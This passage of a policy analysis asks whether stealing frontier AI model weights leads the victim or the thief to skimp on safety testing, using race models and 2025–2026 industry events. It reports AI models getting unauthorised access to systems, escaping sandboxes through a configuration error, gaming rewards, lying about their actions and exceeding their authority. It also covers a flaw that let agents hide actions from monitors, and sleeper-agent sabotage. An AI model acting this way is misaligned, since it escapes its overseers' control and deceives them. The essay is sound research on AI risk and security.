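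If the discount rate is 0.3 and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.15 a year, the numbers above give a cutoff distance for tied firms of about 0.5, or six months of progress at full speed. Safety needs a year to cover that distance, so the firms pause only if they expect to wait a year or less.

Suppose the victim is six months of progress ahead of the thief and 0.3 above the threshold. Continuing to race is worth about 4.65 to the victim, while pausing and letting the thief catch up is worth 4.38, so the victim races to protect its lead. (The unit is what each firm would earn in a year if both had the victim's capability.) If the thief then steals the weights, the victim has no lead left to protect. Racing is now worth 4.00 to each firm and pausing together is worth 4.34, so both pause, which makes the world safer but leaves the victim poorer than before the theft.

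More generally, tied firms that follow the pacing strategy never go faster than a leader would at the same distance from the threshold. If both sides follow it before and after a theft, the theft may slow them down but can't speed them up. If both follow the racing strategy, they are already at full speed, so the theft changes nothing.

A theft could make the victim and the thief switch from pacing to racing. Both are equilibria in the middle region, and a victim whose best model has just been stolen may no longer believe that the thief will hold back. The thief may expect retaliation and decide to race first. People who expect a theft to cause hurry have their best objection to the game-theoretic model here, because it assumes that each side can predict the other's strategy, and a theft may destroy their confidence that they can.

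*Racing to Ruin* models trust between two firms that each decide when to stop racing for good. Each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, and at high trust two rational firms rarely race forever. If a theft persuades the victim that the thief is the type that never stops, it could remove the chance of restraint, even though both sides would have preferred to stop.

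### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

Two firms can respond to each other only if each knows how far the other has got. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that has agreed to pace can secretly race throughout the lag and build a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone notices. With g = 0.5, a six-month lag allows a hidden three-month lead. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it can't undo that lead.

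A low effective hazard still rules out pacing, and a hazard above the upper limit still allows it at any lag. In between, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. This result also requires that the hazard never reaches the upper limit, however far ahead of safety the firms are. With the same numbers as before, the longest tolerable lag is about 1.8 years at a hazard of 0.15, but only four months at 0.11. When the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile, even a fairly short period of secrecy can end pacing.

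A secret theft is less likely to lead to restraint than a known one. In the example above, the victim pauses because it knows that its lead is gone. If it doesn't know about the theft, it has no new reason to hurry, but it keeps racing because it thinks it's still six months ahead. The thief knows that the two are level, but it has no reason to pause alone while the victim races.

Discovering the theft later could make matters worse, because the victim would learn that the thief had had the model for months but not what it had built since. Even a thief that had paused would struggle to prove it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by revealing progress before deployment, but a thief that let them in would have to reveal the theft.

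Faster detection doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. At intermediate levels of trust, better information can break an agreement to stop immediately, until even better information makes the agreement possible again. If detection is slow enough, there is always an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, even if each is certain the other is rational.

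### Where the model fits a real theft badly

The players in both models are firms that maximise profit. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but a state has other aims. It might value its citizens' lives as well as its companies' profits, which would make restraint easier. It might also fear domination by its rival more than an accident, and so keep racing at a level of risk that would make a company stop.

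The theoretical model assumes that a disaster ends both firms' profits, which gives each firm a reason to slow down. A criminal group with a stolen AI model has no such stake in the industry's future and little reason to slow down. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will act as if the hazard were low, even if it is high. The theoretical model also assumes that the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so a second firm with the same capability adds no danger. A real theft could add danger, because the stolen copy may have no safeguards and a careless owner.

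The hazard needed to make the firms prefer pacing depends heavily on how profitable progress is. If joint racing made profits grow at 1.0 a year instead of 0.2, with g still at 0.5, the firms would prefer pacing only when the effective hazard reached 0.5 a year, which is about a 39% chance of disaster in a given year. Companies that expect AI profits to grow this quickly would have to see a very high risk of disaster before they slowed down out of self-interest.

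The example also gives both firms the same top speed. A thief with few chips would soon fall behind again, and the victim would regain a lead worth protecting. The pause might then end before safety caught up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a race that could end in disaster, has the same limitation because its two players are identical.

For the question of testing, the most serious limit of Fudenberg and Koh's model is that safety improves at the same speed whatever the firms do. A firm can be reckless only by developing too fast. It can't keep the same pace and cut its testing from three months to one, which is what people fear a victim or a thief would do. Gan also keeps safety effort fixed in his main case. When he forces all three developers to raise it from 5% to 25% of their computing power, they also raise capability research from 50%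 to 75%. They can do both because they take the computing power from their customers. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%.

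## Does losing its lead make the victim test less?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose only how fast to develop. An older paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013, published in *AI and Society* in 2016), models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, which is closer to what people fear a victim would change.

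Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. It gets 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity, meaning how much it minds the rival winning. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and explain that a team with an enmity of 0.4 finds a rival's win 40% as bad as a disaster. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

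### How much safety a lead allows

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Winning is then worth at most s − Δ to it, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore stays behind if

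s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can get without losing first place, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss theft, but their formula is easy to apply to it. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If a theft reduces the lead to 0.1, the leader chooses 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises from 25% to 87.5%.

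Suppose complete safety would take ten months of precautions. If the theft shrinks the victim's lead from six months to one, the victim cuts its precautions from seven and a half months to about five weeks. Before the theft, it could spend more time on safety than its whole lead, because the second team could overtake it only by accepting an 85% chance of disaster. After the theft, the thief can win by being only slightly more reckless than the victim.

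The table gives the leader's safety level for other leads and enmities.

| Lead | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A theft that removes only part of a very long lead may not make the victim less safe. If enmity is 0.8 and the lead falls from 1.0 to 0.8, the victim can still choose complete safety. The lead is also measured against the closest competitor, so if an American rival was already 0.1 behind the victim, a thief that also gets within 0.1 doesn't reduce the victim's safety any further.

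All teams in the model have the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the second team's. So the victim's precautions depend on how badly the thief wants to beat it. A thief that only wants the AI model for surveillance has little reason to take risks to win, so the victim can be careful. A government that would regard an American victory as a catastrophe puts the victim under much more pressure to cut precautions.

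### What the victim knows

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, their formulas give a 37.5% chance of disaster. The chance rises to 63% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 59% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows it has a close rival cuts safety much more than a team that knows nothing, which settles for a middling level.

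This makes an undetected theft look less bad than a detected one. In the example above, a victim that didn't know about the theft would still choose 0.75. The thief, only 0.1 behind, could win with a safety level just below 0.65, which would leave about a 35% chance of disaster. If both knew about the theft, the chance would be 87.5%. Fudenberg and Koh's model implies the opposite, because a victim that knows its lead is gone may pause. The results differ mainly because Armstrong's teams can't agree to wait for each other.

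In the race the formula describes, all teams move once, at the same time, and only one wins. A real victim can watch what the thief does, change its plans and try again with its next model, while still selling its current one. The formula also gives the safest stable outcome. Safety levels down to Δ are stable too, but in the theft example that only widens each result to a range, 0.6–0.75 before the theft and 0.1–0.125 after it.

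The model is more useful for predicting the direction of the change than its size. It predicts that two tied teams would take no precautions and that disaster would be certain, whereas real developers with close rivals still test their AI systems. One reason for the difference is that the model has no small accidents. A team either succeeds or ruins everyone, so it never gets a warning that would make it more careful, and it never loses customers because of a minor failure.

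### OpenAI's testing in 2025

The best recent evidence that developers hurry when their lead shrinks comes from OpenAI. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, and its app became the most popular free app in Apple's store. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model impressive and promised to "pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. Soon afterwards he admitted that OpenAI had lost some of its lead, the technology writer Javier Pastor reported.

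So a developer that lost part of its lead to a Chinese company publicly promised to release sooner, but Altman didn't say the developer would test less. A company can also release a model early by leaving out features or publishing something it had already finished.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a newer and more capable model, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI had promised to check whether specially trained versions of its models could help with biological weapons, but had checked only older, weaker models. It also tested intermediate versions of unfinished models. A former employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said those versions were almost identical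 to the final ones.

These reports fit the model's prediction, but they don't show that DeepSeek caused the cuts. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* names only American rivals (Google, Meta and xAI). Windows Central quoted one person familiar with the testing who gave a different reason: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster". A company with many impatient customers might hurry even without a close rival.

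Testing can also get shorter because it has become more efficient. OpenAI said it had automated many of its tests, and Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the same lead allows more safety when safety work takes less time. If automation cut the time needed for complete safety from ten months to two, a one-month lead would count as 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the leader's safety level would rise from 0.125 to 0.625. But automation doesn't explain the missing biological tests or the complaints about resources.

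### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down several times even though Chinese developers were only months behind. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

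OpenAI had another reason to slow down. On 7 August it said its unreleased model Astra might be able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing its own model over cyber risks. Anthropic had promised to pause training if it couldn't control a model, but weakened that promise in February.

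Anthropic also paused work after discovering that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. It stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had resumed most of this training by the end of August.

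In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. The pause also covered internal use, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems and found previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed before restarting training on 1 October.

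On 28 September OpenAI also confirmed that it had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always report its actions accurately, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian account of a Reuters story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it also fell short of the company's standard for staying within authorised limits. OpenAI gave no new release date, although its annual developer conference was about to begin. But it still had new products to offer, having released GPT-6 Astra and two other models earlier that month, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

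OpenAI reported that these decisions caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But the pauses were partial, and in August OpenAI continued its smaller training runs, other research and work for customers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators from METR and Redwood Research later reported that an earlier pilot review had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

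### Why OpenAI hurried in one year and paused in the next

The 2026 pauses followed the developers' own accidents and test results. In 2025 a rival had gained ground, but OpenAI had no comparable accident. Neither year therefore shows what a developer would do if it lost its lead and found a serious fault at the same time, the situation OpenBrain faces in AI 2027.

OpenAI could also pause training in 2026 without falling behind China. Its two main pauses lasted 25 days in total, roughly an eighth to a fifth of an American lead of four to six and a half months. Moonshot itself still placed its Kimi K3 behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Armstrong and colleagues' model also predicts complete safety if the necessary safety work takes one month and the lead is four months.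 So the pauses don't refute the view that a developer with a one-month lead would cut its tests.

They are harder to reconcile with competition at home. OpenAI held back its largest run while other American developers could have gained on it, though Anthropic was pausing some of its training at about the same time. The accidents probably changed the incentives, because a company whose models have broken into other organisations' systems may face lawsuits, new regulation and angry customers if it carries on as before. Safety work then also protects the company, which the theoretical model leaves out.

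Anthropic's account of the spring suggests that a developer doesn't always need a public scandal to act on problems it has found. In February it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main training environments, the tasks on which its models practise, for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty and put those back only after fixing them. Anthropic took these steps before outsiders complained, though it reported them itself, and only after its later accidents.

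A theft would therefore probably lead the victim to cut back most on tests that look for problems nobody has noticed yet. Developers have stopped when they had clear evidence of danger, but they get much of that evidence from testing. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that it deceived people and exceeded its authority. A victim hurrying to rebuild its lead might have run fewer of those tests and released the model without knowing about these problems.

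Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that developers should pace themselves by taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than by delaying for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her comments, warned that market pressure might limit how long the restraint would last. It also noted that several senior safety staff, including Heidecke, had recently left OpenAI.

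### Security work can slow the victim

A theft also gives the victim a reason to slow down. If the thief can break in again, any new lead will disappear the same way, so the victim has to improve its security before it can benefit from going faster.

Anthropic had to do some of this work merely because a theft had become more likely. In April it decided that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's defences weren't keeping up. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training for security and safeguards. Product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team could return to its old work only after meeting strict security conditions, which most had done by early summer. A developer that had just lost its best model would probably have to do at least as much.

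Slower development doesn't necessarily mean more safety testing. Anthropic had to suspend cyber evaluations, which are safety tests, until it could run them securely. Security and safety teams also compete for some of the same engineers. But when OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems, it moved safety and alignment work first, so those teams could restart before others.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the delay from improving security would make the victim less careful. Suppose the victim is one month ahead after the theft and spends two months on security while the thief continues at full speed. The victim would then be a month behind and have even less time for testing. A government could shorten the delay by lending the victim security staff, as the White House does in AI 2027.

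### The Soviet bomb and the American response

The best-documented older case is the American reaction to the first Soviet atomic bomb. In 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. The CIA had thought the most likely date for a first Soviet test was mid-1953, so the United States lost almost four years of its expected lead.

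President Truman first expanded the production of ordinary atomic bombs, approving in October a plan that officials had started preparing before the Soviet test. The harder question was whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. On 30 October the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously recommended against an all-out effort. Most of them thought the United States should never build the weapon. The commissioners also opposed the effort, by three votes to two.

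Losing its nuclear lead led the United States to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb, and the discovery of Fuchs's theft made that work more urgent. When Truman decided on 31 January 1950 that the work should continue, the debate in Washington had been mainly about the Soviet test. Fuchs had confessed to a British interrogator a week earlier, but his arrest became public only on 3 February. Because Fuchs had also known about early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, military planners worried that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. Later in February the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for all-out development, and on 10 March Truman made the project a matter of the highest urgency and ordered preparations for production.

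The order to hurry came before anyone knew how to build the bomb. The existing design turned out not to work, and Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a better one only in early 1951. The Americans tested it in November 1952.

The evidence that safety suffered is weaker. Oppenheimer's committee objected mainly on moral and strategic grounds, and few people in the debate worried that the laboratory would skip tests. The Atomic Energy Commission did lower one safety standard. It had previously decided against testing bombs in the continental United States except in a national emergency. In December 1950 Truman approved a site in Nevada, and the first explosion there followed within six weeks. Later tests spread fallout over nearby communities. However, the Korean War, which had begun in June 1950, probably influenced the choice of Nevada more than Fuchs did.

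In March 1954 the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test exploded with a force of 15 megatons. Its designers had expected about six because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A slower programme might or might not have caught the error.

In 1954 the commission also removed a cautious adviser when it withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, after a hearing that examined his opposition to the hydrogen bomb at length. That same year the military received a few "emergency capability" hydrogen bombs before engineers had completed the normal development process, which is the clearest sign that hurry shortened safety work. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own thermonuclear device, so the Americans were responding to more than the theft of 1945.

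## Does a stolen model lose value fast enough to rush the thief?

For most purposes, a stolen model stays useful to the thief until the thief's own models catch up, even though the victim may have a better one within weeks. Catching up takes roughly as long as the thief was behind at the time of the theft. A thief that was six months behind has about six months, even if the victim finishes a better model after two.

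In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo, the director of RAND's Meselson Center, about this loss of value. Nevo replied that newer models matter if the worry is which country has the best AI, but that a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would have been. A gain of years sounds too large for a Chinese developer in 2026, but it could be right for a state with hardly any AI industry. Nevo was more concerned that someone would use a stolen model to do something terrible, which a better model at the victim's company wouldn't prevent.

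### How much of the shelf life testing uses up

Chinese developers were about four to six and a half months behind in late 2026. If one of them stole a model and needed a month to get it running, roughly as DeepCent does in AI 2027, the stolen model would then be better than its own for three to five and a half months. Two months of testing would take up 67% of the shorter period or 36% of the longer one. The table adds a shorter and a longer lag.

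| Thief's lag | Time left after one month of set-up | Share used by two months of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 100% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 67% |
| 6.5 months | 5.5 months | 36% |
| 13 months | 12 months | 17% |

Without the theft, a thief with no models of its own would download the best free model, which could leave it only three months behind the best closed models. The researcher Longpre puts the gap between the best closed and free models at three to six months, according to Briefly's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*.

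The 13-month figure comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. It reports that, based on computing power alone, Chinese developers should be about that far behind, and that the Institute for Progress thinks distillation closes roughly half the gap. If the victim stopped distillation after a theft, the thief's own models would improve more slowly, so the stolen model would stay ahead of them for longer.

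The stolen model's advantage is largest at the start and shrinks as the thief's own models improve, so the percentages above, which weight every month of use equally, understate the loss from testing. If each month's value is proportional to the remaining advantage, a thief who tests for two months loses 60% of the total value with a lag of six and a half months, and 89% with a lag of four.

A thief that steals an unreleased model has more time, since estimates of the lag usually count from public releases. If the victim was two months from releasing the model, the lag is six to eight and a half months, and testing takes 27–40% of the time left after set-up. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models are China's main target.

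So the closest rival has the least time to test a stolen model, but it also gains the least from having one.

### If the thief builds on the stolen model

The thief can also keep training the stolen model. Suppose the thief's own models are five months behind it, and four of those months remain after set-up. If further training improves the stolen model half as fast as the thief's own models are improving, the gap closes at half the speed and lasts eight months instead of four. Two months of testing alongside this training then use 25% of that time instead of 50%. If the stolen model improves as fast as the thief's own models, they never catch up, and the thief may as well abandon them. However, each round of training can change how the stolen model behaves, so the thief would have to repeat some of the tests.

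The calculation is different if the thief uses the model for AI research. Suppose the stolen model multiplies the thief's overall pace of progress by k, and the thief's own models have the same effect once they are equally good. If the thief spends two months testing the stolen model before using it, the thief makes two months of ordinary progress in that time instead of 2k months. The thief never makes up the difference of 2(k − 1) months.

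| Speed-up from the stolen model (k) | Ordinary progress lost to two months of testing |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6 days |
| 1.5 | 1 month |
| 3 | 4 months |
| 5 | 8 months |

How quickly a stolen model loses its value is a poor guide to how much pressure the thief is under to rush. With a lag of five months and a research speed-up of 3, the thief's own models would be as good as the stolen one after only 40 days of use. The stolen model would lose its value quickly because it had sped up the thief's research so much. The thief would be in a hurry to start that research whether or not the victim was about to release something better.

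A thief therefore loses little by taking time to test a modest research assistant, but a lot by taking time to test a powerful one. A model that can do most AI research by itself could also do more harm if it were misaligned. The speed-ups of 1.5 and 3 in AI 2027 apply only to algorithmic progress, and a thief with few chips would probably gain less overall.

### When to use a cyber weapon

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) studies a similar choice for cyber weapons. Someone who knows a secret way into a target's computers may expose it by using it now, but if they wait, the target may fix the flaw first.

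In the model, persistence, P, is the chance that a weapon still works in the next period if it isn't used, and stealth, S, is the chance that it still works if it is. The owner knows the current stakes, s, but only the distribution of future stakes. A payoff one period later is worth w times as much as the same payoff now, and V is the value of owning the weapon.

Using the weapon today is worth s + wSV, which is today's gain plus the value of a weapon that may have survived. Waiting is worth wPV. The owner should therefore use it when the stakes reach a threshold T:

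T = wV(P − S)

If the stakes are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, V and T can be worked out together. The owner can always wait, and gains an extra s − T whenever the stakes are above the threshold. On average that extra gain is (1 − T)²/2, so

V = wPV + (1 − T)²/2

With w = 0.9, S = 0.5 and P = 0.9, V is about 1.035 and T is about 0.37, so the owner uses the weapon in 63% of periods. If P is only 0.6, V falls to about 0.915 and T to 0.08, and the owner uses the weapon in 92% of periods because there is less to gain from saving a weapon that may soon stop working.

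Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It relied on four previously unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, so they infer that its persistence was low. It was also designed to avoid detection, which it did for 17 months. Under their model, it was therefore best to use Stuxnet early, and they think it was used early.

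A stolen AI model also loses value while the thief waits, but running a copy doesn't use it up, and the victim can't recall it or disable it by fixing a flaw. S is therefore about equal to P, and the threshold is close to zero however slowly the model ages. Under the formula, the thief should use the model immediately, because holding it back does not preserve it for later.

The formula also leaves out testing. The owner of a cyber weapon waits for a better occasion to use it, but the owner of an untested AI model might wait to learn whether it's dangerous. Suppose each month of use is worth 1 to the thief, and two months of testing reduce the chance of an accident that does 20 in damage from 15% to 5%. Testing then prevents 2 in expected damage but loses 2 in use, so the thief has no reason to prefer testing or skipping it. If most of the damage would fall on other people and the thief ignores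 that part, the thief does better by skipping the tests.

The comparison works better for the flaws that a stolen hacking model finds. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws in two popular browsers over three years, so the owner of a secret flaw could once expect it to last. They also argue that when people put more effort into finding flaws, each one is less likely to last, which leads its owner to use it sooner. If the victim's customers have the same model as the thief, they may find the same flaws and fix them. The thief then has a reason to attack within weeks, even though the model itself will keep working.

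A way into the victim's network can stop working once the thief uses it, which is why China waits for a better model before stealing one in the AI 2027 scenario. Banerjee mentions that a thief might get only one chance, but wouldn't be surprised if it got many, because security is hard. A thief that could steal again would be under less pressure to use the first model quickly.

### What slows the thief down

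The thief's biggest problem is probably chips. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what happens if developers improve their models mainly by giving them more computing power for each task, instead of training larger ones. If each task takes 100 times as much computing power, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. The training cost the thief avoids also shrinks, because the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by about three quarters every year. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 billion at the time of the theft would cost about $500 million six months later.

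Nevo calls the cost of running a stolen model negligible, at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. The cost may be negligible for a thief who wants help with one attack, but not for the large-scale use that Ord has in mind. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, but a thief that put stolen weights on someone else's servers would risk discovery.

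The Cipher Brief suggests that a thief short of chips could use distillation to transfer the stolen model's abilities to a smaller model that needs fewer of them. DeepSeek has done this with its own R1 model. Training the smaller model would use up some of the time before the stolen model becomes outdated, and the victim's tests of the original wouldn't show whether the smaller model was safe.

Unfamiliar software is a less certain obstacle. In a forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant estimated that a thief with only a list of named weights would need from many person-months to millions of person-years to make them work, depending on how many new ideas went into the model. Google's published Gemma model took a fair amount of work to run properly, even though its developers had described how it worked. But participants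 thought that anyone who could steal the weights could probably steal much of the code too. Nevo likewise considers the architecture a small problem compared with training a model.

These obstacles delay the thief without making it more careful. If the lag is four months and set-up takes two months instead of one, two months of testing would use up the remaining time. The thief could save time by starting tests during set-up, but it needs some of the same engineers and chips for both.

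The thief's wish to hide the theft has a more mixed effect. Banerjee points out that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. If the thief offered the model to the public or published the weights, the developer could enter the phrase and recognise its model. A state also risks a diplomatic crisis if others learn that it stole the model. A thief worried about discovery would probably keep the model to itself, so it would have no launch date or waiting customers. It could begin with a few closely watched tasks and expand gradually. But it would also have no outside evaluators, and nobody else would know if it skipped these precautions.

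A thief may also suspect that the victim tampered with the model. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that seem harmless in tests and misbehave later, as The Cipher Brief notes in discussing possible Chinese sabotage of American AI. A developer expecting a theft could plant similar behavior in its own model. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, warns that covert sabotage may be very hard to detect and may at first only make a system perform gradually worse. Fear of sabotage is therefore the best reason for a thief to test the model thoroughly before relying on it. The thief would look mainly for sabotage aimed at itself, though some of those tests might also reveal ordinary misalignment. It could also stop testing after finding nothing, since sleeper agents pass ordinary tests.

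### States, companies and criminal groups

A state that steals a model to use as a research tool has the most to lose by waiting if the model greatly speeds up AI research. It doesn't need to sell anything, and it can probably afford to lose money while it tests the model. But officials who believe the victim is racing towards a decisive advantage may not accept losing four months of progress. If the speed-up is small, they may worry more about a trap or an accident in their own computing centres.

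Officials can also delay a model's release for their own reasons. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines how Beijing would handle a home-grown model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. In one version, ministries and selected companies get access first. Officials keep evaluating the model because nobody wants to take the blame for releasing it, until the widening gap with American models pushes them to approve it. Meanwhile, the Ministry of State Security uses it to look for flaws in foreign systems. A stolen model could likewise be used in secret long before a cautious public release.

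One contributor gave staged access a 65% chance, while another thought the government would most likely keep the model secret. Both were guessing about a model that a Chinese company built itself, and the state would have more reason to keep a stolen one secret.

A company that wants customers is under a different kind of time pressure, because customers will compare its product with the best one on sale. The victim's next release matters more to the company than its own lag. If the victim is two months from releasing a better model, a company that spends one month on set-up and two on testing would bring the stolen model to market a month too late. The company would probably use the stolen model to improve its own products instead of selling it directly, partly to avoid the secret phrase. It would have to test what customers care about, such as reliability, but could more easily drop tests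 for dangers they wouldn't notice.

China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. They could therefore be strongly tempted by a chance to take customers from those two, but a company with so little revenue would struggle to serve millions of new users.

A criminal group has little reason to wait for a better occasion. Axelrod and Iliev use credit card thieves as an example of people whose stakes are about the same every day, and who should start using a cyber weapon as soon as they can and keep using it for as long as they can. A gang using a stolen model for fraud or extortion is in a similar position. It would probably start at once even if the model would stay useful for five years. It may check that the model works and doesn't reveal who is using it, but it has no obvious reason to pay for months of alignment tests.

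Another of Banerjee's cases is an activist who steals weights to publish them. The activist may not run the model at all, and everyone who downloads it then decides separately whether to test it. Activists are also less likely than states to get past a leading developer's defences.

The argument that thieves rush because a stolen model soon loses value therefore applies best to a company close behind the victim. A state may hurry because the model is so useful, and a criminal group may skip tests because it never intended to run them.

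### Releases after the alleged distillation campaigns

The Chinese companies that American developers accuse of distillation release new models quickly, but that speed doesn't necessarily mean that copying led them to hurry their testing. Z.AI released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and some observers compared the two, Briefly reports. A week is hardly enough time to collect a model's answers, train on them and prepare a release, so Z.AI must have done most of the work before Opus 4.6 came out. The short gap therefore doesn't show how long Z.AI tested GLM-5 or whether it copied Opus 4.6.

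Longpre told Fast Company Middle East that companies put out variants every one or two weeks by adjusting an existing model, for example with more reinforcement learning, instead of training a new one. He compared these variants to software patches. A small change may need less testing than a new model, so frequent releases needn't mean that a company has lowered its standards.

Missing safeguards are also weak evidence of haste. Anthropic says that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But even a copier that took its time could produce a model without them, because it can select answers that teach coding and leave out refusals. ChinaTalk observes that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out seemingly without close scrutiny, but it is mainly referring to the Chinese government's checks, and the companies may have done more testing than they published.

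Dates can at least set an upper limit on how long a model was tested. If a company trains a model on answers it collected until June and releases it in August, it can't have tested the finished model for more than two months. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's alleged campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could follow the process from data collection to launch. Its public account doesn't include how long MiniMax tested that model or earlier ones, and we would need both figures to tell whether copying shortened the tests.

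Even a clear finding about distillation would be hard to apply to stolen weights. A thief who has the weights can start much sooner than a distiller but can't keep its copy up to date as easily, so it has more reason to hurry than the companies in the public record.

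## Do the two pressures feed each other?

A victim may test less because it has lost its lead, and a thief may test less because it wants to use the stolen model straight away. Both could happen without either side reacting to the other, in which case the theft would lead each side to cut testing only once. The pressures feed each other only if each side also cuts testing because the other does.

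### The loop as two equations

Let x be the number of months the victim spends testing a new model, and y the number the thief spends:

x = a + by

y = c + dx

The victim would test for a months if the thief did no testing at all, and it adds b months for every month the thief tests. For the thief, c and d mean the same. Combining the equations gives

x = (a + bc)/(1 − bd)

So if a theft lowers a by one month, the victim's testing falls by 1/(1 − bd) months.

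Suppose a is 2, c is 1, and b and d are both 0.5. The victim tests for 3.33 months and its rival for 2.67. The rival then steals the victim's model, which lowers a to 1. The victim cuts its testing by a month, the thief responds by cutting half a month, the victim cuts another quarter of a month, and so on until both test for two months. The victim has cut 1.33 months in total, a third more than if the thief hadn't responded. If b and d were 0.8, the victim would cut 2.78 months in total.

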